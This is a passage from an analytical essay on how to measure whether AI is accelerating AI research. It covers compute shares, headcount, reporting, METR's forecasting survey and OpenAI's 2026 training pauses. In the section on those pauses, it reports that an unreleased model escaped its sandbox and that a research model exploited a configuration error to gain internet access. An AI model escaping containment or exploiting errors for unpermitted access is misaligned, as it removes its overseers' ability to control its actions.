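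Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the capital share, meaning compute's share of all R&D spending. It should rise as AI takes over work from people, and companies could calculate it from their ordinary accounts. But it also rises when a company buys a bigger training run. Suppose a laboratory spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on everything else, giving a share of 75%. Spending another $2 billion on training would raise the share to 83% without automating anything. A breakdown of compute use would distinguish the two cases. Comparing the inference that staff use with the inference sold to customers would also help separate automation from company growth.

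Headcount is just as hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues expect automation to eventually reduce the number of researchers a company needs. Before that, people may become more valuable because they do the work AI still can't, and the company may hire more of them.

Measures of automation can also understate increases in potential research speed when AI already does most of the work. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 90% of the work instantly, research could go at most ten times as fast. At 95%, the limit would double to 20 times.

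Chan and colleagues consider data on compute use highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources to its rivals. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide averages. Averages would protect companies but hide differences between laboratories that could help separate the two views. A company might also understate automation to avoid regulation, so outside organisations could collect the data under a common protocol. As Burtsev warns, fast progress alone proves little, so the data would have to cover several generations of models.

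Public contests offer a small-scale test of the measurement in the table's last row. In April 2026, METR published a note classifying contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun as human or agent work. A laboratory could keep a similar record of its own training improvements and how much compute each one saved. Credit would often be unclear, as when a person has the idea and an agent makes it work.

### Could the training pauses of 2026 serve as experiments?

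A safety pause might provide the outside interruption that a comparison between laboratories needs. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training twice in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause in August, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox. The company also shifted resources towards safety. The second pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

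Neither pause works as a natural experiment. The September pause interrupted training and AI assistance at the same time. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says it resumed both reinforcement learning and "internal inference of our frontier models" on the same day. Under either view, progress should slow when training stops and researchers lose their best agents. To separate the views, a company would have to withdraw the agents while training and experiments continued, or do the reverse.

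Eleven days is also too short, because at 15 ECI points a year, a company gains about 0.45 points in that time. Even at twice that rate, it would gain less than the one point between Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The pause itself may have produced few measurements, because NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company also stopped evaluating its most capable models.

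OpenAI kept using its other resources during the pauses. When the company restricted work on Astra in August, researchers moved other experiments onto most of the spare chips. In September, some AI labour went into security, as teams of agents attacked OpenAI's own research environments to find weaknesses. Frontier training then resumed without internet access. If models improved more slowly afterwards, the new restrictions could be the cause, and if they improved at the usual rate, the other experiments might have made up for the lost time.

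Anthropic would be the obvious company to compare with OpenAI, but it also paused some training in 2026. Its pauses would be more informative only if it had interrupted either training or AI assistance, but not both.

OpenAI could still use its internal records to check whether teams that relied heavily on its frontier models ran fewer experiments during the September pause than teams that rarely used them. The pause covered the company's most capable models, so staff could presumably keep using older ones. Security work may have taken more time from some teams than from others, which would distort the result. At best, the comparison would measure how much daily research depends on the newest agents, but not how much they speed up the development of the next model.

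### A threshold set in advance

Deciding beforehand what would count as an acceleration also helps. In August, METR (2025) published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

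Fitting six years of progress into two is a very high threshold. If training compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would grow about 11-million-fold in six years. To grow that much in two years, effective compute would have to grow 3,375-fold a year. If training compute still grew fivefold a year, efficiency would have to grow 675-fold, nearly six times its old rate on a logarithmic scale. METR's later estimate for Anthropic, a rough doubling of the pace at one company, is well short of this. The last two-year period that could qualify starts at the beginning of 2027.

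Respondents also said what evidence would change their forecasts. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. Superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would change neither group's forecasts much, because many respondents already expected models to reach the top of it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts surveyed would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

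Reaching the threshold wouldn't by itself favour the feedback loop view, since effective compute includes chips as well as algorithms. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much, and that improvements after pretraining were the most likely part to speed up. Anyone checking the forecast should therefore report gains from chips and algorithms separately.

The medians come from only 18 people, and METR calls some of them fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on certain questions. The definition depends on how much more compute a team would have needed to match a newer model with the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. A hypothetical panel of experts would decide when two models were equally good, mainly by judging their economic value. Since the panel is not a real one, people could still disagree in 2029 about whether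 the acceleration had happened.
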